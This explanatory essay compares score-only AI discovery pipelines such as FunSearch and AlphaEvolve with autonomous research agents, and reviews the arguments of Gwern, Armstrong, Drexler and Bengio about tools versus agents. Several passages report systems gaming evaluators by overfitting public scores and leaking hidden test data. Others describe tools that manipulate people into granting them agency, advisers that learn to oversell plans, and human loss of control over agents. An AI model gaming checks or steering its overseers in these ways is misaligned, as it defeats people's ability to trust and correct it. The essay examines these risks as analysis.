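# Commercial and scientific pressure toward autonomous discovery agents

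## Score-only pipelines and autonomous discovery agents

AI discovery systems are programs that search for new results in mathematics and the sciences, such as a faster algorithm, a tighter bound on an open problem or a compound that might become a drug. Many recent systems are built around a large language model, but they differ considerably in how much they leave to it. In a score-only pipeline, the model only writes candidate answers. A fixed program or measurement, called the evaluator, scores each candidate, and the model's output has no effect except through that score. An autonomous discovery agent decides what to try next and acts on that decision over many steps, for example by running code or experiments. Much of the work of 2026 falls between these two designs.

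### The score-only loop

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, is the simplest example of the loop. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tested it on several problems, including online bin packing. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed immediately and permanently in a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. A common rule of thumb, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. The researchers wrote the surrounding program and left one function for the search to rewrite. That function uses the incoming item and the space left in every bin to give each bin a score, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The search started with best fit as this function.

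Each turn of the loop starts with the search rule, the procedure that decides which earlier candidates the model gets to see. FunSearch keeps its programs in several separate populations, or islands. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring short programs with high scores. Programs with identical results form a cluster, and a cluster *i* with score *s_i* comes up with probability

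P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The temperature T falls steadily as the island fills, then jumps back to its starting value. At T = 1, a cluster is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores a point lower, and at T = 0.25 it is about 55 times as likely. The search therefore explores broadly, concentrates on high-scoring clusters, and then explores broadly again, without input from the language model.

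FunSearch then pastes the two programs into a prompt, the weaker one first, and adds the header of a third function. The model writes the body. The evaluator runs the new function on a set of packing problems and combines the results into a score. FunSearch throws away programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output, and stores the rest in the archive, on the island their parents came from. Every four hours it also wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands.

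The published results took on the order of a million samples from a model that the researchers had picked for speed over quality. They measured each heuristic by how many more bins it used than a theoretical minimum. On OR1, the smallest set of a standard benchmark, best fit used 5.81% more and FunSearch's heuristic used 5.30% more. On OR4, whose instances are larger than any the search had trained on, the difference was greater, at 4.94% against 2.47%. The strategy was easy to read from the code. Suppose items range in size from 20 to 100, an item of size 60 arrives, and two bins have 75 and 120 units free. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 15 that no later item can fill. FunSearch's heuristics tend to use the tighter bin only when the fit is nearly exact, and otherwise choose a bin that will still have useful space for later items.

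Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea, and think it makes little use of context about the problem. They say the design works best when the evaluator is fast, the score reflects small improvements, and people can isolate the part of the program that matters. Theorem proving fell outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a partial proof.

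*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as FunSearch's successor. The system keeps FunSearch's loop but enlarges nearly every part of it. FunSearch evolved one Python function of ten or twenty lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language. A single evaluation can take hours, compared with FunSearch's limit of twenty minutes, and AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Unlike FunSearch, it also benefits from stronger models. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

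Two optional features depart slightly from the score-only design. The model can suggest instructions for its own future prompts, and a separate model call can grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the score. Neither gives the model control over the search rule or the task. Google now sells the system with the same basic design. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced its general availability in July 2026 in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The service includes the models, the program database and the software that assembles prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. Customers have to build the evaluator themselves.

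AlphaEvolve is a score-only pipeline, although Novikov and colleagues call it a coding agent and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) applies that term to the whole family. Its loop runs for hours without human intervention, but the model inside it determines only what the next candidate looks like.

### Which decisions the system makes

Getting from FunSearch to an autonomous scientist takes several changes, and a developer can make any of them without the others.

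FunSearch's model has no memory between prompts, so it sees only the past attempts that the search rule includes. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four such systems and found that about 30% of the code lines added during a search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Some of this may be sensible backtracking, but a model that cannot see the history cannot distinguish it from needless repetition. A developer can instead let the model carry on one long conversation or keep notes, and choose for itself what to retain.

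Score-only pipelines also limit testing. The model learns how a program behaves only through calls to the evaluator, which count against a budget. A person designing a packing rule would first try it on a few awkward sequences. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model do this on the same bin-packing task, using sequences the model generates, while the official ones stay hidden.

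Developers have also handed agents parts of the search rule. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that do this only partially. In AlgoEvo, an agent decides when to inspect, edit or evaluate code, but a fixed formula picks the earlier design that guides each step. Vesper's agents can read the whole database of past attempts, but a fixed rule chooses their starting program. EvoX rewrites its own selection policy only when a fixed monitor finds that progress has stalled. The AgentDiscover system lets its agent choose which past attempts to revisit and which directions to drop.

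All of these systems still get their question from a person. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?" According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months on their part, finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it to valid solutions. People also changed the question during FunSearch's work on cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. The search first found a program that raised a known lower bound on how fast such sets can grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted the next search to objects with that symmetry. That search raised the bound to 2.2202, a larger gain than the first.

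Some systems also choose the research question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates its own research ideas, runs the code, analyses the results, writes a manuscript and puts it through simulated peer review. Unlike the earlier changes, this one undermines the evaluator, because nobody can write a scoring program in advance for a question the system has yet to choose. The system could write one itself, but then the score would no longer come from outside. Human readers or other models judge the work instead, or an experiment tests it.

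The last decision is whether to act in the physical world. Tasks that need manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments, and robots carry them out and return the results to the software. Such laboratories predate language models. King, who led the field's early work, describes a robot scientist named Adam that represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish them, and revised the probability of each. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery and used the results of each round to choose the next.

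A laboratory like Eve can run physical experiments all day while a fixed procedure chooses each compound and the compounds are judged by a measured number. In how much it decides for itself, Eve may be closer to FunSearch than to The AI Scientist, even though The AI Scientist does no laboratory work.

The autonomy scales common in this literature can mislead, because one project can fit several levels at once. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, uses three levels: a "tool" carries out set tasks, an "analyst" conducts analysis within limits set by people, and a "scientist" forms hypotheses of its own. This improves on a plain division into automated and not automated, but aמ single project can still span the levels. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web research, rates the use of AI in research and development on a five-level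 scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, where the AI plans and iterates within objectives that people define. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2, where the AI follows a procedure that people have specified. A system's level also does not follow from how capable its model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, and illustrates this by holding the model, the tools and the user's request constant while changing only how much the user takes part.

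Calling a system "autonomous" can mean that it decides what to remember, what to test, which earlier work to build on, what to ask, or whether to act outside the computer. The claim means little until someone has checked which of these decisions the system makes.

### Free inside, scored at the exit

Evaluator-scored agents, a large group of recent systems, direct their own search and make most of the decisions on that list, but their results count only if an outside evaluator scores them well. In AgentDiscover, for instance, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can write tools and run any experiments it chooses. A separate server holds the evaluator, which scores the programs the agent submits without considering how the agent produced them.

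An evaluator can be stricter than a numerical score. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) uses teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. It combines them with formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a result is correct. Sergey Shirobokov also helped design AlphaEvolve. This check is arguably what makes it reasonable to give the agents freedom, because nobody has to follow an agent's reasoning to trust a proof that a computer has verified.

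How well the arrangement works depends on the quality of the gate. Peng and colleagues withhold a candidate's printed output from the agent because a program could use it to leak information about the hidden test data. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work gave high scores to programs that had not solved the task. Score-only pipelines have the same weakness. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored programs from programming contests on the private tests that decide the real ranking, and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of their problems. An agent that can run its own experiments probably has more ways to find a flaw in the scoring, but a blind search will also end up exploiting one if the score rewards it.

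The gate also covers only what the agent submits, not the money the agent spends on a hopeless approach or anything else it does in the sandbox.

### Karnofsky's distinction and the two questions

The distinction between tools and agents predates these systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for ignoring it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, but a tool only reports the action, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always keep the calculation separate from the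 execution, and that people could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data by dropping reviews that had proved unnecessary. Karnofsky had also heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrun their rivals, and answered that this called for security measures against reckless launches but did not justify assuming that advanced AI had to be an agent.

FunSearch is clearly a tool by Karnofsky's test, because it outputs a program and people decide whether to use it. So is any proposal tool, meaning a system that suggests hypotheses, designs or programs and leaves the choice and the testing to people or to a fixed procedure. Evaluator-scored agents are harder to classify, because they choose and carry out many actions themselves, but their final output is still a program that people can use or reject. Karnofsky's test depends on who makes that final decision, while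 most of what developers have delegated to AI systems since 2023 comes before it.

The reply about rivals has since grown into an economic argument, above all in the essayist Gwern's case that agents will beat tools at the tools' own work. The argument combines two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether the field is moving toward agents, with developers handing over more of these decisions than they used to. The second is whether competition forces them to. Developers might hand decisions over because models have become good enough and agents are in fashion, even if pipelines still give equally good results for the money. A funder who preferred pipelines could then keep them without losing much. But if agents find more for the same budget, a laboratory that keeps using pipelines will fall behind, and it will need a reason that justifies falling behind.

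## The case that agents will displace tools

Gwern wrote *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in reply to the proposal that, for safety, AI systems should only answer questions, and people should approve and carry out every action. One of the essay's examples is a model that has learned from a large set of chemical structures which ones are useful drugs. It labels new compounds as promising or not, and doctors decide which to try and run the trials. Gwern thinks this arrangement is unstable because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. He makes two independent claims. The economic claim is that agents get more done because nobody has to approve each step. The intelligence claim is that agents are also better at thinking, including the predictions that tools are built to make.

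### The cost of waiting for people

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, which limits what a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If human approval takes a fraction *p* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*p* times faster. In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half the time a trading algorithm needs to reach a decision, so improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of decisions. As the software improves, the person causes a growing share of the delay, and the gain from removing the person grows.

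Removing the wait for human approval speeds up research more when the rest of the cycle is short. Suppose a search needs one hour of computing per cycle and then waits seven hours for a scientist to approve the next step. Without the wait, the search runs eight times faster and completes 8,760 cycles in a year of continuous running instead of 1,095. If each cycle instead needs a three-week experiment, removing the same seven hours saves only about 1.4% of the time, and the laboratory finishes 17 full cycles a year either way.

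Even the eightfold gain holds only if each step depends on the one before. A laboratory with eight unrelated searches could run them in rotation and keep its computer busy all day. Each search would still take as long as before, but the laboratory would do as much computing as if nobody had to approve anything.

Gwern adds that people eventually stop improving the results, citing advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting their opponents' human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. A scientist who approves experiments might likewise stop improving the results. But a laboratory may need years to find out that it approved the wrong experiment,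 whereas chess teams find out within hours who played better.

The essay also appeals to demand, arguing that a driver wants to be at the destination and that good directions are only a substitute. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly says that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. This interest is good evidence of demand, but it only weakly supports the claim that agents do better research.

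The economic claim is mainly a problem for proposal tools, where a person must approve each suggestion before it is tested. It hardly affects a score-only pipeline such as FunSearch, where nobody approves individual candidates. People spend their time writing the evaluator before the search and reading the results afterward.

The economic claim would be refuted if laboratories stopped requiring human approval and got no more results for the same time and money. This might happen because experiments took up most of the time anyway, or because the agents' mistakes wasted more than waiting for approval had. Evidence that teams of people and software kept outperforming software alone on the same computing budget would also count against the claim, since the people's contribution would then justify their cost.

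### Choosing what to learn from

To support the intelligence claim, Gwern lists choices that an AI system could make for itself: which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to compute, which data to train on, how to design its own network and which experiments to run in the outside world. These choices matter because most data are redundant. A system learns almost nothing from another example of something it already predicts well, but it may learn a lot from a single example of something unfamiliar.

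Choosing which examples to learn from can greatly reduce how many are needed. Gwern cites a theoretical result for a toy problem in which it cuts the number from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed. Suppose an alloy changes its structure at some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the change happens above or below the temperature tested. A researcher who fixes all the temperatures in advance needs about 1,000 tests to find the answer to within a degree, while one who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten.

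Reducing the number of experiments saves the most time when each experiment is slow, which is also when the economic case for removing approvals is weakest. If each experiment takes three weeks, reaching an answer in ten experiments instead of twelve saves six weeks. Removing a seven-hour approval from all ten saves less than three days.

But the midpoint rule is a fixed procedure that a person can write in one line. Several of Gwern's other examples, such as clinical trials that stop early once the answer is clear, also follow fixed rules. Gwern's typical tool is a model that makes its best guess from a fixed set of data, whereas score-only pipelines and the robot scientist Eve already use their results to guide what they try next. Examples like these show that using feedback beats ignoring it. To prefer an agent over a pipeline, a developer also needs to know that a language model will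 use the feedback better than a good fixed rule.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it can do better when other actions help. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time for its exploration to pay off.

Those conditions are hard to meet on a limited budget. An agent with $100 might spend $40 discovering that plain sampling works best, while a pipeline would have spent the whole $100 on sampling. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and sometimes use data less efficiently. He claims an advantage for them only in the long run. A funder choosing a system this year needs to know how long that advantage will take to appear.

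The intelligence claim would be doubtful if agents repeatedly did no better than fixed search rules with the same model, evaluator and total budget, and if stronger models did not change this. The budget would have to include what the agent uses to read its notes and run its own tests. Researchers began publishing such comparisons in 2026. Peng and colleagues, for example, ran the same agent with and without its own experiments.

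### Armstrong's argument from good advice

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any competition. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing the person owns. For almost any goal, the best plan will therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan is. The plan might not include this step explicitly. It could be a complicated plan that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

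One commenter objected that a tool given a finite instruction, such as to do something and then stop, would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that making a tool stop after it gives its advice does not limit what the advice contains. Armstrong also called this argument somewhat weaker than an earlier one about AI goals, and accepted that nobody yet knew how far the toy example applied to real systems.

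In scientific discovery, Armstrong's argument applies only to systems that people ask for plans. It does not apply to FunSearch's bin-packing rules, which give no advice. A tool that plans a research programme might well recommend letting software run the furnaces, but that would be the best plan only if agents work better. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on something like Gwern's conclusion and cannot be used to support it. It does add a way for agents to spread without pressure from rivals, since people might adopt them on a tool's advice.

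### The Bitter Lesson and the search rule

The history of AI gives a better reason to expect models to outdo hand-written search rules. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a general method that uses much more computation eventually overtakes the system. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, and Sutton saw the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning were the two methods that seemed to keep improving with more computation.

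Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply this to score-only pipelines. A developer who fixes the search rule before the run is betting that they understand the problem better than the model will. Under a fixed rule, a stronger model can write better candidates but cannot improve the search, whereas a model that runs the search can improve both. The standard search algorithms are well documented in the text that models train on, so a model can pick one, combine several or abandon them partway through. However, Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not analyse which strategies their agents used, so the agents may mostly have rediscovered familiar rules.

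Sutton's lesson does not clearly favour either side. FunSearch contains very little knowledge about packing and relies on an enormous number of samples, which resembles the massive search that won at chess. Agents also have parts designed by people, such as AgentDiscover's database, the message it sends the agent after every submission and its system for starting new sessions with a clear memory.

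The lesson does lead to a testable prediction, that systems with less human design should gain more when the model improves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SimpleEvol* on systems that write heuristics for routing and scheduling problems, using ten models of different abilities. They scored each system's human design by adding the number of components that select or route candidates, the number of different kinds of request the system makes to the model, and the logarithm of the number of calls. They then measured how steeply the quality of the heuristics rose with the model's results on general benchmarks. The table gives this slope for finding the shortest tour of a set of cities and for planning delivery routes for vehicles of limited capacity.

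| System | Human-design score | Slope, shortest tour | Slope, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The order is exactly what Sutton's lesson implies, but it covers only four systems. The quality measure also magnifies differences between heuristics that are already good. It is roughly the reciprocal of the gap between a heuristic's solutions and a reference solution, so cutting the gap from 2% to 1% raises the score about 45 times as much as cutting it from 10% to 9%.

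SimpleEvol is also barely an agent. Its model reads a record of its earlier attempts and writes the next one, but a fixed evaluator tests every attempt and the model cannot run its own experiments. The result is therefore stronger evidence for showing a model its history than for letting it run the whole search. Some fixed structure also helped. When Zhu and colleagues tested a small model without the rule that keeps the best heuristic so far in its view, the gap on delivery routes rose from 3.1% to 11.5%.

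Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a reason to separate simplicity from autonomy in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 fixed search rules across 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No other rule reliably beat their baseline, which always builds on the best program found so far. The full recipe of OpenEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, came last.

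This fits Sutton's warning about elaborate human designs, but the baseline that performed so well is also a fixed rule. The researchers did better by starting several rules at once, dropping the weakest at set checkpoints and giving their budget to the others. The best version raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%, and no language model made any of the decisions. The models studied were fairly small, with at most 120 billion parameters. A frontier model might manage the search better than the fixed schedule did, but these results give no direct evidence of that.

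### Experiments that nobody has published

Mathematics and programming have automatic checks that need little computing, so a system can get as much feedback as its computing budget allows. In the physical sciences, the case for agents depends more on a shortage of data. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that in mathematics, coding and science, models have nearly used up what they can learn from human data, and that new discoveries lie outside those data. Further progress would have to come from systems that act and learn from the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software.

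Silver and Sutton also think that having humans judge ideas before they are tested limits what a system can achieve. If an expert rates the system's proposed experiments in this way, it cannot learn to find good ideas that the expert underrates. Requiring approval would then slow the work and also filter out some of the most original proposals. It would presumably filter out many bad ones too, and a laboratory with expensive equipment may accept that trade-off.

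Periodic Labs, a startup that builds AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to run, makes a more specific version of the argument about data. In their launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), founders Liam Fedus (formerly of OpenAI) and Ekin Dogus Cubuk (formerly of Google DeepMind) call intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for new knowledge. The company's laboratories are supposed to supply data that exist nowhere else, including the failures that scientists seldom publish. Midha (2025) made the same case in *Investing in Periodic Labs*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the company's $300 million founding round. One of Midha's examples is that published values for formation enthalpy, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements, are so noisy that models trained on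 them do not predict well enough.

Fedus went further in a podcast interview that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Two groups can run the same experiment and get different results. A paper may say only that its authors synthesised a material, and leave out a huge number of details that affected the outcome. Nearly all the experiments reported online worked, so a model that learns from them gets a badly biased picture of what is possible. Fedus thinks even a superintelligent system that had absorbed all human knowledge could only produce a set of hypotheses, and somebody would have to run an experiment to find out which was true.

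Periodic's first model, Neon, gives this some support. Periodic trained it on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how the atoms in a material are arranged. 机器之心 reports that Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. The laboratory data seem to have helped Neon interpret results, which is a different skill from deciding what to try next.

The argument from missing data shows that someone has to run more experiments and record the failures. Robots following a fixed plan could do both. Fedus and Midha, who each have a financial stake in the answer, also want AI to control the laboratory. Their case depends on Gwern's claim about intelligence, that an agent would choose better experiments than a fixed plan or a person would. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that AI systems must learn from slow,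 costly and only partly informative tests, but proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while the AI keeps reviewing hypotheses as results come in.

### What displacement would also require

Agents could outperform tools without displacing them. For tools to disappear, buyers must also be able to switch to agents, they must gain more than they lose by switching, and no rule may prevent the switch.

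A laboratory that does experiments by hand must buy robots before software can take them over. For agents to displace tools, buyers must also be able to tell that the agent is better, which is easy when software scores the results and hard when the value of a research programme becomes clear only years later. Falling behind must also do real harm to those who don't switch. A trading firm that is slower than its rivals loses money immediately, while a university group that finds a slightly weaker bound may lose the credit but can keep using the same methods for years.

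Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". That exception could include an agent that finds more but costs too much, since someone has to pay for its failed experiments and check its results. If the search in the earlier example produces results eight times faster but people have to check them all, much of the wait moves from searching to checking.

Gwern also concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many systems fail at once "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will remain. The essay's example is the American military, which promised to keep a person in control of its drones while operational demands were slowly reducing that person's role to a formality. Rules seem likely to erode when the people who must follow them would gain from breaking them, but they may last longer where an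 outside authority enforces them. In Gwern's drug example, an agent that chose compounds perfectly would still need people's permission to test them on patients.

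## The case that tools will keep their place

Karnofsky's 2012 critique distinguished tools from agents and also made a forecast. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky thought people should picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a person's range of abilities, as a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered that such a tool would be hard to build, and that it was not obvious that AGI would or should take that form. Whether tools will survive is a separate question from whether they should. Someone can expect agents to outcompete tools and still want a law against agents, and such a law would not show that tools were competitive. Among later defenders of tools, the computer scientist Boaz Barak mainly makes a prediction, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, mainly makes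 a recommendation, and Eric Drexler makes both.

### Intelligence from static data

Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and does not defend the position that Gwern attacks. Barak argues that tools and agents specialise in different things more than they compete. Barak's *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) compares a language model to a forklift. Someone who could never carry 300 kilograms can move that weight with a forklift, so it makes sense to measure the strength of the driver and the machine together. A language model adds intelligence to its user in the same way.

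Developers first train a language model to predict how texts continue, using a fixed collection of data, and then adapt it into a chatbot or an agent with much less training. Barak estimated that the first stage takes 99.9% of the computation for a system like GPT-3.5. If intelligence grows with the computation spent on training, nearly all of the model's intelligence comes from the stage in which it takes no actions. Barak doubts that a system could learn as much by acting, because it would have to wait for the result of each action. His example is a training run of 3.6 trillion steps.

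The wait matters more in some sciences than in others. If each step needed one second of feedback, a million copies working in parallel would finish such a run in about six weeks. If each step needed a three-week experiment, a million laboratories would take about 200,000 years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a model can learn more from a well-chosen experiment than from a word of text, but it suggests that Barak's argument is strongest where experiments are slow. In mathematics the wait is short, because software can check each proof, as it did for AlphaProof.

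Barak gives a good reason to expect that models trained on static data will remain in use as parts of larger systems. But FunSearch and AgentDiscover both run on a language model, so the model stays in use whichever design wins. Whatever directs the model can also be an AI, which developers can make from the same model with a little more training or just a prompt.

Critics reply that anyone can put a predictive model in a loop and get an agent, and that competition gives them a reason to do it. They are almost completely right about finished products. If, by Barak's own figure, turning a model into an agent takes a thousandth of the computation needed to train it, a rival who already has the model can add the agent with little more computation. But Barak's argument still affects who is likely to end up with power. When many agents get most of their intelligence from the same model, Barak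 thinks a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent.

### Services in place of one general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a broader case, describing AI development as the production of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that produces bounded results for a task using limited time and resources. Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot of history, psychology and engineering, but it would still only turn one text into another.

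Drexler thinks that a large enough collection of services, including services that develop new services, could do everything people want from AGI. Buyers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and a single self-modifying agent would offer them "no compelling value" beyond that and be harder to build. Drexler is partly describing how companies already worked in 2019 and partly advising them to continue, because developers can test separate components and use some to check others.

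Drexler's sketch of an automated engineering service closely resembles AlphaEvolve. One component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the conversation into formal specifications. The core of the service then generates designs, simulates them, scores them against the client's objectives and constraints, and stores useful results in a library for later jobs. Gwern would count the time the client spends giving guidance as delay, but Drexler counts that guidance as part of the product, because a design is only valuable if it is what the client wanted.

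Drexler agrees with Gwern that in missile guidance and high-frequency trading, anyone who waits for a person to decide will lose. But strategic decisions are less urgent, and mistakes in them do more harm. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and Drexler expects senior people to keep the choice for themselves.

A research laboratory makes both kinds of decision. Its director can take a week to choose between two research programmes, but nobody wants to approve each choice the search makes among 5,000 old programs to revise next. Under Drexler's reasoning, the director would make the first choice and software would make the second. That software could be a fixed search rule or an agent, since Drexler counts stable agents with limited tasks as services. An agent scored by an evaluator therefore fits the services model, and the success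 of such agents would not refute Drexler.

Drexler also considers a danger close to the one Armstrong described, that a tool's advice will steer the people who take it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and clients accept it half the time, while plan B is worth 7 and clients accept it 90% of the time. An adviser trained on the results it gets will recommend B, which yields 6.3 on average, compared with 5 for A. It will also learn to make its plans sound better than they are. Drexler proposes instead to train it on how good each plan would be if the client accepted it. The adviser would then recommend A and would not be rewarded for persuasion. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing and harmful.

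Drexler largely grants the objection that a service that can plan is already most of an agent. There is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, people could combine services into an agent, and Drexler expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it. Calling a system a service therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe. The objection is weaker against the claim about value, because a laboratory that already gets good designs from a planning service may gain little from giving that service goals that persist after the job is done.

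Drexler's account of specialised systems has held up less well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler had argued that optimising a system for one task would strip out its other abilities, so that an efficient translator would never plan a vehicle's route. One general model can now do both. In a score-only pipeline, the surrounding program restricts the model, and a developer can rewrite that program much more easily than retrain the model. Drexler's own reappraisal, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends the services model to language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That may be true of the whole system, but its parts are no longer necessarily limited to one job each.

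### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) fear that people will lose control of AI agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they recommend building "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without trying to change it. It would be a tool that suggests theories for people to test and experiments for them to run.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The weight of a theory T, given data D, follows the rule

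P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

Here P(D | T) is the probability of seeing those data if the theory is true, and L(T) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival must fit the data about a thousand times better to draw level. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine averages over all the theories:

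P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories explain equally well why a battery overheats. One attributes it to fast charging. The other attributes it to an impurity and takes three more bits to state, so the theories get weights of 8/9 and 1/9. If someone charges the battery slowly, the chance of overheating is 5% under the charging theory and 95% under the impurity theory. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate 5%, while Scientist AI would average the two predictions by weight and estimate 15%. Bengio and colleagues value this caution because the less likely theory may be the one that predicts harm.

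The system would use the same numbers to choose experiments. If someone charges the battery slowly and it overheats, the weight of the impurity theory rises from 11% to 70%. If it stays cool, the weight falls below 1%. Repeating the fast charge would not change the weights if both theories predicted the same result. Scientist AI would favour experiments with a high information gain, which is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. People would then run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data.

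Nobody can sum over every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation. Generative flow networks would learn to produce candidate theories in proportion to a score, which keeps several good theories under consideration. Another network would learn to estimate information gain from simulated experiments. For each simulation, the system would pick an experiment and a theory, then generate the result that the theory predicts.

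This directly answers Gwern's claim that agents learn better because they choose their own data. Bengio and colleagues agree that the choice of data matters, but they get that benefit from a probability calculation. No one knows whether the calculation will work on hard problems. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models. A network can also miss a good theory completely if it never searches nearby.

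Some proponents of tool AI argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. The system would output only probabilities and keep no memory between questions, and its training would never depend on what happened after people read its answers. It would also learn to distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true", so that it could explain human opinions without adopting them.

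Bengio and colleagues want the system to help scientists, to help researchers design safer superintelligent AI, and to act as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, under every plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if the risk was too high. Using the system as a guardrail assumes that other people will build agents anyway.

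### What LawZero has reported since

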